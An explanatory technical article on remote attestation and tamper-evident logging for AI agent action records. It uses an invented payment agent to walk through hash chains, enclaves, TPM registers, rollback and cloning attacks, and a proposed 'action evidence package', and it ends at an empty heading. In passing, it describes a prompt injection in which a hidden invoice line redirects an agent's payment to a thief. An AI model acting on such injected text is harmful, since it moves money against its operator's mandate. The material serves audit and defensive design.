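# Remote attestation for AI agent action logs

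## What a signed agent log proves, and what remote attestation adds

Remote attestation lets a computer give a distant party signed evidence of the software it has loaded. The signature comes from the hardware, not the software. Attestation is typically used to decide whether to admit a laptop to a company network or release a decryption key to a device. Researchers now propose using it for the logs of AI agents. In these programs, a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or paying a bill, and other software carries them out.

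An agent's orchestrator is the program that calls the model, carries out the tool calls the model requests and usually writes the log. Each log entry, called an action record, describes what the agent did, on whose authority, with what inputs and with what outcome. The operator, which is the organisation that runs the agent, often controls the machine as well. An outsider checking the operator's conduct therefore has to rely on a log that the operator's own software wrote.

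Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in its Annex I. Zhao also points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent, or who should write them.

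### A payment and its record

Consider an invented case, which will recur with each design below. A furniture maker runs an agent that pays supplier invoices. The finance director has signed a mandate that lets the agent pay any approved supplier up to 5,000 euros per invoice. A timber merchant sends an invoice for 4,000 euros, the model proposes the payment, and the orchestrator compares the amount with the cap and sends the order to the bank. Then it writes this:

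```
number:   812
action:   pay 4,000 EUR to timber merchant
mandate:  M-17, cap 5,000 EUR, signed by finance director
inputs:   hash of the invoice
outcome:  accepted by bank, reference B-9031
time:     6 October 2026, 14:02
previous: hash of record 811
```

The orchestrator signs the record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. If someone without the private key later changes 4,000 to 3,000 in the record, the check fails.

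The last line makes the log a hash chain, in which each record contains the hash of the one before. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever its input changes. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine, computes each link in this way:

`hash(n) = SHA-256( hash(n−1), n, contents of record n )`

Its checking routine starts at the first record, recomputes every hash and reports the first break, which may be a gap in the numbering, a wrong link to the previous record or a record whose contents no longer match its hash. An edit to record 812 would break the link from record 813. But someone with full control of the log can edit record 812 and recompute the hashes from there on, which makes the new chain internally consistent. Only someone who kept a copy of an old hash out of the editor's reach can then detect the edit.

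Transparency logs supply that outside copy. A transparency log is an append-only register, public or shared, to which an operator submits hashes of its records so that it cannot replace those records unnoticed. *NovaFabric* (2026), another recording system for agents, traces the idea from Haber and Stornetta's linked timestamps to Certificate Transparency, the internet-wide register of website certificates. Most such registers arrange the hashes as a Merkle tree, in which each record's hash is a leaf and pairs of hashes are hashed together, level by level, until a single hash remains at the top. Changing one record changes every hash on the path from its leaf to the top.

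The tree makes checking cheap. To prove that a record is in a log of 80 million, the log's keeper has to supply one neighbouring hash per level, about 27 in all, and the checker recomputes the top. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, compared the two structures at that size and found that a plain hash chain might need an 800 MB trace where their tree needed a 3 KB proof. Their design also lets the keeper prove that today's log extends the one an auditor saw last month. Neither proof helps if nobody asks for it, and a dishonest keeper can show different logs to different people, so Crosby and Wallach require auditors who regularly demand proofs and compare what they have received. (Cutting records off the end of a log, or restoring an old copy of it, is a separate problem with its own defences.)

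### Why a false record still verifies

Suppose the agent paid 6,000 euros, over the cap, and the furniture maker wants to hide this from its auditor. The furniture maker changes the orchestrator so that it records 4,000 instead. The orchestrator signs the record as usual, and the signature verifies. The hash chain is intact because nobody has edited the log since. Submitting the record to a transparency log only makes the false record permanent. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that, in their own scheme, a malicious client can insert garbage and the log will preserve it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) states that the signature proves that a key held by the runtime produced the record, but does not establish what the runtime was.

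Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* on a real coding agent, aider. They gave its orchestrator a hash chain over its own record, then made the orchestrator write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. This was expected, because a hash chain can only show whether entries were changed after they were written, not whether they were true.

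Their survey of existing software is more informative. None of the sixteen agent frameworks surveyed keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the runtime. Three keep an append-only log, but the runtime itself writes it, and the other thirteen keep no such log. A language model judged this from the source code. A second vendor's model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found that none passed, but no human annotator checked this property.

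A record can mislead even when nobody is dishonest. Dai and colleagues also ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used research agent. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, the orchestrator refused the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. These faults and calls refused for a bad argument left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, yet each of those records looked complete.

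### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation addresses which program held the key, a question that Sokolov's point leaves open. In the designs that matter most here, the orchestrator runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a machine that hardware isolates from everything else on it, including the operating system and the administrator. The procedure is as follows.

1. **Measuring.** Before the orchestrator starts, the hardware, or firmware that the manufacturer controls, computes a cryptographic hash of the software and configuration it is loading. This hash is the measurement. The orchestrator that writes 4,000 for 6,000 differs from the original by at least a few bytes, so it has a different measurement.
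2. **Requesting a report.** The orchestrator creates a key pair inside the TEE and keeps the private half there. It asks the hardware for an attestation report and passes along some bytes of its own choosing, the report data. These might be a hash of its new public key together with a nonce, a fresh random value that the checking party has just sent.
3. **Signing.** The hardware signs the measurement and the report data together. It uses an attestation key, a private key that software should never be able to read.
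4. **Checking.** The verifier follows the certificates from the attestation key up to the manufacturer's root certificate, checks the signature, compares the measurement with a reference value (the measurement that approved software should have) and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.

Details vary by product. Nitro Enclaves is the TEE sold by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The Nitro Hypervisor, the layer that separates customers' machines from one another, signs its reports, which have optional fields for a public key, a nonce and arbitrary data. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* lists the basic checks for a related product: decode the document, extract its contents, verify the certificate chain and verify the signature. These checks show only that a genuine machine loaded something. To learn what software it loaded, a verifier has to compare the document's contents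 with a reference value, and AWS customers who use an outside verification service have to build that comparison themselves.

Genuine hardware reports that it loaded software with a certain measurement, and that software put a public key into the report data. Record 812 verifies under that key, so either the measured orchestrator signed the record or someone obtained its private key. This inference fails if an attacker can forge the report, as researchers have done.

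The nonce stops an impostor from replaying an old report, which is the purpose AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document* gives for it. But it shows only that the hardware signed after the verifier chose the nonce. An auditor who sends a nonce in December gets a report from December, which does not show what the orchestrator was doing in October. The standard architecture for attestation calls this a "rough" time and adds that in many TEEs the only clock is outside the protected area, where the TEE cannot trust it. The "14:02" in record 812 may well come from a clock that the operator can set.

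### Who has to do what

That architecture is RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind most internet protocols. It names the parties involved. The attester, here the machine running the orchestrator, produces evidence about itself. The endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign. A reference value provider supplies the expected measurements. The verifier checks the evidence against the endorsement and the expected measurements, then issues a result, and the relying party acts on it. In the payment case, the relying party might be the furniture maker's auditor, deciding whether to accept the log, and the verifier might be a service that the auditor's firm runs.

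Evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to the relying party. In the background-check model, the attester sends the evidence to the relying party, who forwards it to a verifier. The passport model is convenient for a log that someone may read a year later, because the operator can store the result with the record. But unless the operator also stores the evidence, an auditor has to rely on the verifier's judgement without being able to repeat the check.

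Birkholz and colleagues allow one organisation to play several roles. This is harmless in many settings, but here it can defeat the purpose of attestation. If a furniture maker both runs the verifier and supplies the reference values, the auditor again has to take the furniture maker's word.

### TPMs, enclaves and confidential virtual machines

The hardware comes in three main kinds, and they protect different things. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small security component, often a separate chip, that keeps measurements in registers. During startup each piece of software hashes the next one before starting it, and the TPM folds the new hash into a register:

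`new value = hash( old value, measurement of next component )`

The final value depends on every component and on their order. The TPM doesn't collect the measurements itself, so the verifier also has to trust the component that supplies them. A TPM also doesn't isolate the running orchestrator, so an administrator of the live machine can still interfere with it. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that the first two registers of Amazon's virtual TPM always hold constant values, because AWS controls the initial boot code and wants to be able to update it.

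TEEs isolate the running program. RAND's guide *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes hardware that encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only for computation, so the data stays protected even when an attacker controls the operating system. An enclave is a TEE for one program or a small image. Intel SGX and AWS Nitro Enclaves are examples, though Nitro relies on its hypervisor for isolation. A Nitro enclave's report contains separate measurements of the image file, the Linux kernel with its startup code, and the application.

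With Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, the protected environment is an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. The furniture maker could move its existing orchestrator into one almost unchanged, whereas an enclave might require it to rewrite parts. However, a confidential virtual machine has a larger trusted computing base (TCB), meaning all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Its TCB includes an operating system, while an enclave's can be small enough to read. Its initial measurement may also cover little more than the firmware that starts the machine. In that case, the firmware has to measure the operating system, and the operating system has to measure the orchestrator. RFC 9334 calls this layered attestation, and if a layer is missing, everything above it is unmeasured.

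### From a measurement to source code

A measurement is 32 or 48 random-looking bytes, and a reader can't tell from it what the program does. Matching it to a reference value helps only if the reader knows what software produced that value. If the furniture maker supplied the reference value, a match shows that the company ran the program it said it would run, but that program could be the one that writes 4,000 in place of 6,000. Someone other than the operator has to read the source code and connect the measurement to it.

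Two people who compile the same source on different machines often get different files, and so different measurements, because build tools may insert timestamps and file paths into their output, arrange files in whatever order the disk returns them and download whichever version of a library is current that day. A reproducible build removes these differences. The publisher fixes the versions of the compiler and every library, sets the timestamps to a constant and sorts the files, so anyone who follows the same instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical result. The auditor, or an expert she hires, can then read the source, find the line that compares the amount with the cap and the line that writes the amount into the record, build the image and compute the reference value without asking the furniture maker for anything.

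This works only for what the measurement covers. If the orchestrator reads the cap from a settings file outside the image, the furniture maker can raise it from 5,000 to 50,000 euros without changing the measurement. If the orchestrator calls a model over the network, the measurement doesn't cover the model either. Attesting a model version requires measuring the model file itself, and Sokolov observes that not all deployments today commit to the engineering this takes. He also grants that attestation shifts trust rather than removing it, since the auditor must now trust the hardware vendor's endorsements and the verifier's independence.

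### Six claims about one record

Accountants distinguish between whether recorded events happened and whether every event was recorded, and Zhao applies this distinction to agents. Attestation requires finer distinctions, because a reader of record 812 may want proof of any of six things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

| Claim | In the payment case | Evidence that bears on it |
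|---|---|---|
| The record is unaltered | Nobody has changed the amount since the orchestrator signed it | Signature, hash chain, a copy of the latest hash in other hands |
| This software wrote it | The orchestrator that the auditor inspected produced record 812 | Measurement, reproducible build, report data tied to the record or its key |
| It ran on genuine hardware | A real TEE signed the report, and not an emulator | Certificate chain, secrecy of the attestation key |
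| It dates from this time | The payment took place on 6 October | Nonce from that day, trusted clock or outside timestamp |
| The record is true | The bank did send 4,000 euros to the timber merchant | The bank's own records |
| No record is missing | The agent made no other payments | An independent list of all payments |

An attested orchestrator can work correctly and still write something false, because it records what reaches it. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with a small program that changed a failing test's output to a passing one before either the model or the record received it. Even an outside log of the model's traffic then contained the false line. A separate log of how each process had ended exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. The furniture maker could try to alter the bank's reply in the same way, unless the orchestrator authenticates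 the bank from inside the TEE.

A true record can also describe an action that nobody wanted. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) says that current agent credentials authenticate "the container and not the content", so an agent with valid credentials can act outside its mandate a moment later because of a prompt injection, which is text that the model mistakes for instructions. For example, an invoice with a hidden line about a new account number could cause the agent to send the 4,000 euros to a thief. The payment would be under the cap, the software would be approved, and the record of the transfer would be accurate.

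Missing records are the hardest of the six. Zhao proves that the log alone cannot rule them out. A log might hold three payments, all within the mandate. Those may have been the only payments, or the agent may also have paid somebody 9,000 euros and the operator left that payment out. The log is the same in both cases, so any rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict in both, and it cannot safely return "complied". Signatures, hash chains and outside copies don't help, because they cover only what the operator submitted. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, accordingly explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal.

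Attestation helps somewhat with unrecorded actions. If the inspected code always writes a record before it sends a payment, and only that code holds the bank credentials, a payment can go unrecorded only through a bug or another way to access the bank. Bugs are a realistic possibility, and attestation would not detect the gaps in SWE-agent's logs, because the unmodified program has the expected measurement.

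Both Zhao and Dai and colleagues favour, as a remedy, a second record that the orchestrator does not write. Dai and colleagues compared such a record with the agent's own on 84 runs of three agents, using comparison rules fixed in advance. They detected 64 of 66 planted alterations, with no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. Their method assumes that the operator does not falsify the second record too, but they were able to check this against the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls, which matched the second record byte for byte. For payments, the bank statement already provides a second record. But if the furniture maker's staff pay bills from the same account, a transfer that appears on the statement but not in the log might be the agent's or theirs, and the auditor would need the bank to record which of them sent it.

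## Enclave-protected logging before AI agents: SGX-Log and Custos

Researchers put loggers inside enclaves years before anyone proposed doing so for AI agents. They wanted to protect system logs, the records an operating system keeps of logins, connections and program starts, because intruders often erase them. SGX-Log, from 2017, and Custos, from 2020, are two detailed designs. Even with a valid attestation report, an attacker can cut records off the end of a log, restart the logger from an old copy of its state, or interfere with an event before the enclave receives it, and both designs had to deal with these problems.

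### SGX-Log seals the log in blocks

*SGX-Log*, by Karande, Bauman and colleagues, splits an ordinary Linux log server into two parts. The part inside an SGX enclave parses each message, applies the filter rules, protects the message cryptographically and later checks it. The code that reads from the network and writes to disk stays outside because enclave code cannot call the operating system directly.

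The enclave gives every message an authentication code, a short tag that only the holder of a secret key can compute. It derives the keys from a root key in two steps:

`key of block k = Hash( key of block k−1, k )`

`key of message i in block k = Hash( key of message i−1 in block k, i )`

The enclave deletes each message key after deriving the next, and nobody can reverse the hash, so an attacker who obtains the current key cannot forge tags for earlier messages. The block keys let a verifier check one block without deriving the key of every earlier message.

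When a block of up to 100 messages is full, the enclave seals it, which means encrypting it with a key that the processor derives from its hardware secret. The enclave can then store the block on an untrusted disk and decrypt it later on the same machine. Next, the enclave increments a monotonic counter, which can only go up, and seals the next block's key together with the new count. When it reads that key back, it compares the sealed count with the counter and reports a rollback if they differ.

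Karande and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls other processes on the machine and can tap its memory bus. They excluded side channels, which leak secrets through timing or cache use, and attacks that physically open the processor. With SGX, writing the log took 4.84% longer and reading it took 6.29% longer, but they simulated the counter in software with no delay. They argued that a real counter would add no time as long as each increment took less than the roughly 200 milliseconds needed to process a block of 50 messages.

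### Custos signs only when an auditor asks

A busy machine can make hundreds of thousands of system calls a second, far more than SGX-Log can process. Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues (2020) also objected in *CUSTOS* that SGX-Log's encrypted logs don't work with existing analysis tools, and that only the enclave that sealed a log can check it.

In Custos, the log stays readable on the ordinary disk. The enclave creates a signing key pair, publishes the public half and seals the private half. For each event it only updates a running hash. When an auditor sends a challenge, the enclave closes the current block and signs this value:

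`block hash = Hash( event 1, event 2, ..., event n, block number )`

Anyone with the public key can check the result. The challenge contains a nonce, which the enclave signs along with its whole response.

This made logging much faster. Custos took 0.92 microseconds per event, against 0.79 milliseconds for SGX-Log in the same test and 20 milliseconds for a TPM. Paccagnella and colleagues chose a block size that avoided SGX-Log's sealing step, so the comparison favoured SGX-Log. With Custos, application benchmarks ran 1.3% to 6.4% slower than with unprotected logging.

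Custos assumes an attacker who breaks in with few privileges and later gains full control of the operating system. It protects only the events recorded before the attacker gains full control, because afterwards the attacker decides what gets logged. This is a serious limitation for agent logs. The furniture maker in the payment case has full control of its machine from the first day, so there are no events from before a takeover for Custos to protect.

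### Cutting off the end of a log

Suppose the agent's log holds these five records, with hashes shortened to four characters. Record 814 is a payment over the 5,000 euro cap.

| Record | Payment | Hash of previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 810 | 1,200 EUR to glue supplier | 5e0a | 91c4 |
| 811 | 350 EUR to courier | 91c4 | 2b7f |
| 812 | 4,000 EUR to timber merchant | 2b7f | e816 |
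| 813 | 780 EUR to upholsterer | e816 | 40dd |
| 814 | 9,000 EUR to unknown account | 40dd | a39b |

Deleting record 813 would break the chain, because record 814 contains 40dd but record 812 hashes to e816. If the furniture maker deletes record 814 instead, the check passes. The auditor recomputes the hashes of records 810 to 813 and finds that every link between them matches. No remaining record contains a39b, so nothing refers to the missing payment. The four remaining signatures and the attestation report are all genuine. The report identifies the software and its key but doesn't include a record count, so it doesn't reveal the deletion.

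The deletion becomes harder to hide when the agent makes its next payment. If the orchestrator has kept running, it still holds a39b in its protected memory and will link record 815 to it. To continue the log from record 813, the furniture maker has to make the orchestrator lose its memory of record 814.

### Restoring an old state, or running two copies

An enclave loses its memory when it stops, so it seals whatever it needs for the next start. The sealed file sits on a disk the operator controls. If the furniture maker kept the file saved after record 813, it can stop the orchestrator and restart it from that file. The file is authentic and decrypts correctly. The orchestrator then writes a new record 814, perhaps for 500 euros to the courier, and the whole log verifies.

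This is a rollback attack. *MammothDP* (2026), a system for training models on private data, faces a version in which an attacker restores an old copy of the file that records the remaining privacy budget, and so uses the same budget twice. A program cannot distinguish a restart after a rollback from a restart after an ordinary crash, as *Rollbaccine* (2025) points out, so it cannot detect the attack from its own saved data.

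The furniture maker could also start two orchestrators from the same file. One pays the 9,000 euros, the other writes a harmless record 814, and the auditor sees only the second log. Showing different logs to different people is called equivocation. Sealing doesn't prevent it, because SGX gives every copy of an enclave on one machine the same sealing keys and can't tell the copies apart. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, examined 72 applications and found 14 vulnerable to attacks that use duplicate enclaves. Three of those 14 already used monotonic counters to guard against rollback.

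### What a counter adds and costs

Suppose the orchestrator raises a hardware counter each time it writes a record, and the counter stands at 814 after the 9,000 euro payment. The auditor sends a nonce and gets back a signed statement that the count is 814. The log ends at 813, so a record is missing. Restarting from the old file doesn't help the furniture maker either, because the count in the file is 813 and the hardware counter is still at 814. The counter doesn't show what was in the missing record, though.

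Counters are slow. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) reports about 60 milliseconds per increment on Windows. A test server that paused that long for each operation completed about 12 operations a second. Counters also wear out, because each increment writes to a small permanent memory that, according to Paccagnella and colleagues, lasts for about a million writes. A server that logs 32 events a second, which they consider realistic, and writes the counter once every 50 events would reach that limit in about 18 days.

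Agents act much less often than operating systems do, so the counter limits that shaped both older designs would hardly matter for payments. An agent that makes 200 payments a day could increment such a counter for every payment for more than 13 years, and a delay of 60 milliseconds is short compared with the time a language model takes to answer.

Custos avoids most of the overhead by raising the counter only once per start, which takes about 109 milliseconds. At a clean shutdown, it signs the last block and seals the block number with the current count. At the next start, it checks that the sealed count matches the counter, then raises the counter. If an intruder kills the logger, it has no up-to-date sealed file at the next start, so it reports an error and fails its next audit. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes a similar scheme, which also ensures that at most one copy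 of the service runs under a given public key.

While Custos is running, a cumulative hash in enclave memory protects the log against truncation. If that hash covers five events and only four remain on disk, the signed value won't match what the auditor computes. This check can raise false alarms, because a power cut also leaves an out-of-date file and Custos cannot distinguish it from an attack. An administrator has to investigate both.

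### What an outside witness adds and costs

An outside copy of the latest hash exposes truncation as well as later edits. If the auditor's own server acted as the witness and had received a39b, a log ending in 40dd would fail at once. If two orchestrators wrote different versions of record 814 and both had to report to the server, it would also expose the conflict.

Custos uses other machines on the same network as witnesses. Each machine regularly challenges several others chosen at random, checks their latest blocks and stores copies. Paccagnella and colleagues calculated that if half the machines in a network of about 100 were compromised and colluding, and each block needed four copies, an attacker would have about a 5.9% chance of avoiding every honest machine. In their tests, which ran SGX in simulation, the protocol added 1.5% to 2.7% to the network traffic of sending the logs to a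 central server.

They also replayed a recorded attack in which an intruder entered through the Firefox browser, gained full control and erased the logs. Other machines had already copied all the log entries except those from the last two seconds before the takeover. The next audit, three seconds after the erasure, exposed the tampering. But even with such frequent audits, the lost entries included the ones investigators most needed, which showed how the intruder had gained control.

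All these machines belong to one organisation, which is reasonable when the threat is an outside intruder but doesn't help if the organisation itself is under suspicion, since the furniture maker could alter every copy. *Agent Flight Recorder* makes the same objection to AWS's CloudTrail logs, whose integrity checks depend on trusting AWS and so fail if AWS is a party to the dispute. For an agent log, the witness has to be outside the organisation, such as the auditor, the bank or an independent transparency log. The orchestrator must also wait for the witness's receipt before it pays, or the operator can cut the connection and drop the latest record. Each payment therefore depends on the witness being online.

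*Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes an earlier system, ROTE, in which several TEEs maintain a counter together and a majority of them handles every read and write. This replaces the slow hardware counter with network messages, but the operator must not be able to reset all the machines at once.

### Before the event reaches the enclave

Counters and witnesses don't help if the enclave receives false information. SGX-Log assumes that log sources send only valid messages, and it excludes attacks on the path between the operating system and the logger. Custos has a related weakness because it protects an event only once the event reaches the enclave. An intruder who gains control a moment earlier may be able to erase the event.

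Later researchers tried to shorten this delay. *HARDLOG* (2022) notes that existing systems often protect records in batches, sometimes tens of seconds after the events, and proposes a separate audit device. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, dropped the enclave and computed the tags inside the operating system's kernel as each event occurred. Their system, Nitro (unrelated to AWS Nitro), encrypts the tags it stores, because an intruder who can read an old tag can restore it and truncate the log by deleting every later record. They also found that older loggers lost between 31% and 98% of events under heavy load, even without an attack.

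Fast logging does not protect against a dishonest operator. If only the logger runs in the enclave, the orchestrator can run outside it unmeasured and report a 6,000 euro payment as 4,000 euros, and the enclave will sign the false record. *LibSEAL* narrows this gap for internet services by placing the logger inside the library that encrypts their connections, so the enclave receives each request and response directly. For the payment agent, the encrypted connection to the bank would have to end inside the enclave. The logger would then receive the 6,000 euro order, but it would miss a payment sent over another connection.

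### What became of the hardware

The counters that SGX-Log and Custos relied on are now mostly unavailable. Intel removed them from its Linux software starting with version 2.9, according to its 2021 support article *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, which mentions TPMs as a substitute. They remained available on Windows 10. Server processors never offered them because, as Intel explains elsewhere, servers lack the special enclave that supplied both the counter and trusted time. Karande and colleagues tested SGX-Log on desktop processors, as Paccagnella and colleagues did with Custos, but Intel has since dropped SGX from its newer desktop line while keeping it on servers. *CRISP* (2024) describes TPM counters as slow and short-lived too.

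SGX is still in use. Intel added support for Ubuntu 26.04 in a recent release of its Linux software, and in the previous release it removed EPID, an older form of remote attestation. Protected memory was limited to 128 MB when both loggers were built but can now reach 1 TB on large servers, so lack of space is no longer a reason to keep most of a log server outside the enclave.

Newer work has also moved to confidential virtual machines. *PS-UIE* (2026) keeps its log in a small service inside an AMD confidential virtual machine, where it runs at the highest privilege level, with more privilege than Linux. The service updates a virtual TPM register with a hash for every record, and Linux only forwards the log. If the log has been truncated, an auditor who replays its hashes will get a different value from the one in the register, so detecting truncation doesn't require a slow counter. However,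 TPM registers reset at each boot, so records from earlier runs need an outside copy.

The protection depends on how the operator configures the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, explains that a compromised Linux kernel cannot read or modify the privileged service. But some deployments omit that service and run Linux itself at the highest privilege level, so an attacker who takes over the kernel gains the same privileges. PS-UIE also records which programs the machine was allowed to execute rather than what an agent did. Its log could show that the furniture maker had started an altered orchestrator, but it would not record the payments.

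## Binding each action record to an attestation report: the action evidence package

An ordinary attestation report identifies a program, and perhaps a key, but not a particular payment. An orchestrator can connect the report to its log by putting a public key in one report and signing every record with the matching private key, or by obtaining a new report for each record. Sokolov, of the Tyche Institute in Tallinn, works out the second approach. He calls a signed action record an action evidence package (AEP) and ties it to a report the hardware signs at about the same time, so that nobody can later pair that report with a different outcome.

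Sokolov described the idea first in a preprint and then in an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF. In the draft, *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (revision 06, 31 August 2026), he asks the IETF's attestation working group whether existing mechanisms already cover the idea. The draft has no formal standing at the IETF, and Sokolov is the only author of both proposals. He ran both of his experiments on an emulated TPM, software that imitates the chip, so they can show whether the protocol works but not whether real hardware would protect it. His institute has registered a file type for the packages, but registration only reserves a name and doesn't imply that anyone reviewed the format.

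### What the package contains

The draft separates the full action record from a short set of claims about it. The claims are meant to go inside an Entity Attestation Token, a standard format for signed statements about a device or program. Most of the claims are hashes, so they can be sent without the underlying documents.

| Claim | Content | For record 812 |
|---|---|---|
| `aep_action_id` | An identifier for the action | 812 |
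| `aep_authority_ref` | Hash of the authority that the software checked | Hash of mandate M-17 |
| `aep_action_digest` | Hash of the request at the point where it can take effect | Hash of the order to pay 4,000 euros |
| `aep_outcome_digest` | Hash of the outcome | Hash of "accepted by bank, reference B-9031" |
| `aep_previous_digest` (optional) | Hash of the previous record | 2b7f |
| `aep_platform_evidence_ref` | Hash of the attestation report or of the verifier's result | Hash of the report for this payment |
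| `aep_audit_context` (optional) | A label for finding related records | The invoice's file number |

For the action claim, the orchestrator has to hash the order that it actually sends. If it hashed the model's proposal to pay 4,000 euros instead, later code could change the amount to 6,000 before the order went to the bank, and the hash would still match the proposal.

The hash must also cover an agreed sequence of bytes. One program might write a purchase order with the supplier first and the amount second, while another reverses them. The two versions mean the same thing but have different hashes, so an honest record would fail the check. Sokolov requires each deployment to specify the exact bytes but has not yet chosen an encoding or a signature method, so two companies could not build compatible systems from the current draft.

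Hashing a payment order doesn't keep it secret. If the order contains only a supplier's name and an amount up to 5,000 euros, there are 500,000 possible amounts in whole cents. Someone who knows the supplier can use a laptop to hash the order with each amount and see which result matches the recorded hash. Adding a secret random value to the order before hashing it prevents this, but the auditor then needs that value to check the record.

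### How the binding works

Sokolov puts the outcome and the verifier's nonce in the report data, the field that TPMs call qualifying data. He describes the combination in words; as a formula, it might look like this:

```
outcome digest = SHA-256( outcome )
report data    = SHA-256( outcome digest, nonce )
report         = Sign( attestation key; register values, report data )
```

For record 812, the verifier sends the nonce c40e. The bank accepts the payment, and the orchestrator hashes "accepted by bank, reference B-9031" to get 6d21. It hashes 6d21 together with c40e to get 93bf, passes 93bf to the TPM and receives a signed report containing that value. (These hashes are invented and shortened to four characters, as before.)

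Suppose the furniture maker later changes the outcome to "refused by bank" to hide the payment. The verifier hashes the new wording and gets 1fa8, then combines it with c40e and gets 5e77. The signed report contains 93bf, so the record fails verification. The furniture maker can't edit the report without invalidating the signature, and it can't feasibly find another outcome with the hash 6d21.

However, an administrator who can use the attestation key might be able to request a second report. A TPM signs whatever report data it receives, so the administrator could submit 5e77 with the old nonce and get a genuine signature. To prevent this, the verifier has to accept only one report per nonce, within a short time, and keep a copy. Running the orchestrator in a TEE also helps, because an administrator outside the TEE cannot choose the report data for the software inside it.

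The protection also depends on how much of the record is hashed. In record 812, the amount is part of the action, while the outcome contains only the bank's reply and reference number. If the report data covers only the outcome, someone who holds the record-signing key can change the amount, sign the record again and keep the original report. In revision 06, Sokolov instead recommends hashing the nonce with the digest of the whole record, which would expose the change.

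Including a hash of the report in the record is not enough to bind the two, because the furniture maker could write a new record with the same hash and it would still be consistent with the report. The report must also cover the outcome. But a hash cannot be computed over a report that already contains it, so the orchestrator must hash the finished record, then obtain the report, and only then write the claims that refer to the report.

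None of this cryptography is new, as Sokolov acknowledges. Intel SGX has a report data field for this purpose, and Keylime, a system for monitoring servers, continuously checks TPM reports against expected values. His contribution is to apply the method to individual records of what an agent did.

### Four cases on an emulated TPM

To test the binding, Sokolov ran an emulated TPM on one workstation. He simulated a startup that filled registers 0 to 3, using register 3 for the model, with a stand-in hash instead of the hash of a real model file. He then wrote an artificial action record and requested a report with the record's outcome and a nonce in the report data. A small program acting as the verifier checked the signature, the report data and the register values, but not the certificates that would link a real attestation key to a manufacturer.

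| Case | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | Attested |
| B | A different hash in the model's register | Contested: valid signature, wrong register values |
| C | The report from case A, sent in answer to a new nonce | Expired |
| Binding | A forged outcome with the report from case A | Rejected |

All four cases came out as intended. Case B represents an operator replacing an audited model with another, although Sokolov changed only the stand-in hash. Case C tests one kind of staleness, an old nonce, but not expired certificates or reference values. The forged-outcome case tests the new binding most directly. The scripts and results are available only on request, so outsiders can't readily repeat the run.

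The replay in case C and the forged outcome both fail because the value the verifier expects doesn't match the report data. If the deployment hashes the outcome and nonce together, the verifier can't tell from the mismatch alone which one changed. A verifier that keeps its old nonces can hash each one with the recorded outcome and compare the result to the report data. If one matches, the report is old. If none does, the outcome may be false.

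Language models often choose their words partly at random, but this doesn't affect the binding because the report covers the outcome that the orchestrator recorded. However, an auditor can't confirm that outcome by giving the same invoice to the same model, because the model might propose something else. To make a rerun comparable, Sokolov would also measure the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator. The rerun would also need the same numerical software and hardware behaviour, since parallel processors can add numbers in different orders and round them differently.

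### Putting the record into a register

A TPM's registers offer a second place for the record's hash. An orchestrator could fold each record into one of them, as PS-UIE does with its log:

`register after record n = SHA-256( register before record n, digest of record n )`

Suppose the machine restarts just before record 812 and then handles the three payments below. The last is the 9,000 euro payment that breaks the cap.

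| Event | Digest added | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Approved startup | none | 0b3d |
| Record 812 | e816 | 51c9 |
| Record 813 | 40dd | f7a2 |
| Record 814 | a39b | 2e60 |

The auditor sends a nonce and receives a signed report. The report contains a single hash of all the registers she asked about, so she has to recompute 2e60 from the log. She starts from the approved value 0b3d, adds the digests from the log in order and arrives at 2e60. She then hashes this together with the values of the other registers and compares the result with the signed hash. If the furniture maker has deleted record 814, her calculation stops at f7a2 and the comparison fails. It also fails if a record has been changed or reordered.

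The nonce is essential because without it, someone could delete every record after 813 and present an old report that matches the shortened log. Even with the nonce, the evidence does not show a payment that the orchestrator never recorded.

Sokolov added this procedure in revision 06 and combines it with the formula above by also putting the nonce and record digest in the report data. The register changes with every record, so nobody can publish its final value in advance as a reference value. With this procedure, the verifier can approve the register's value before the first record and calculate later values from the log.

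### The run against Veraison

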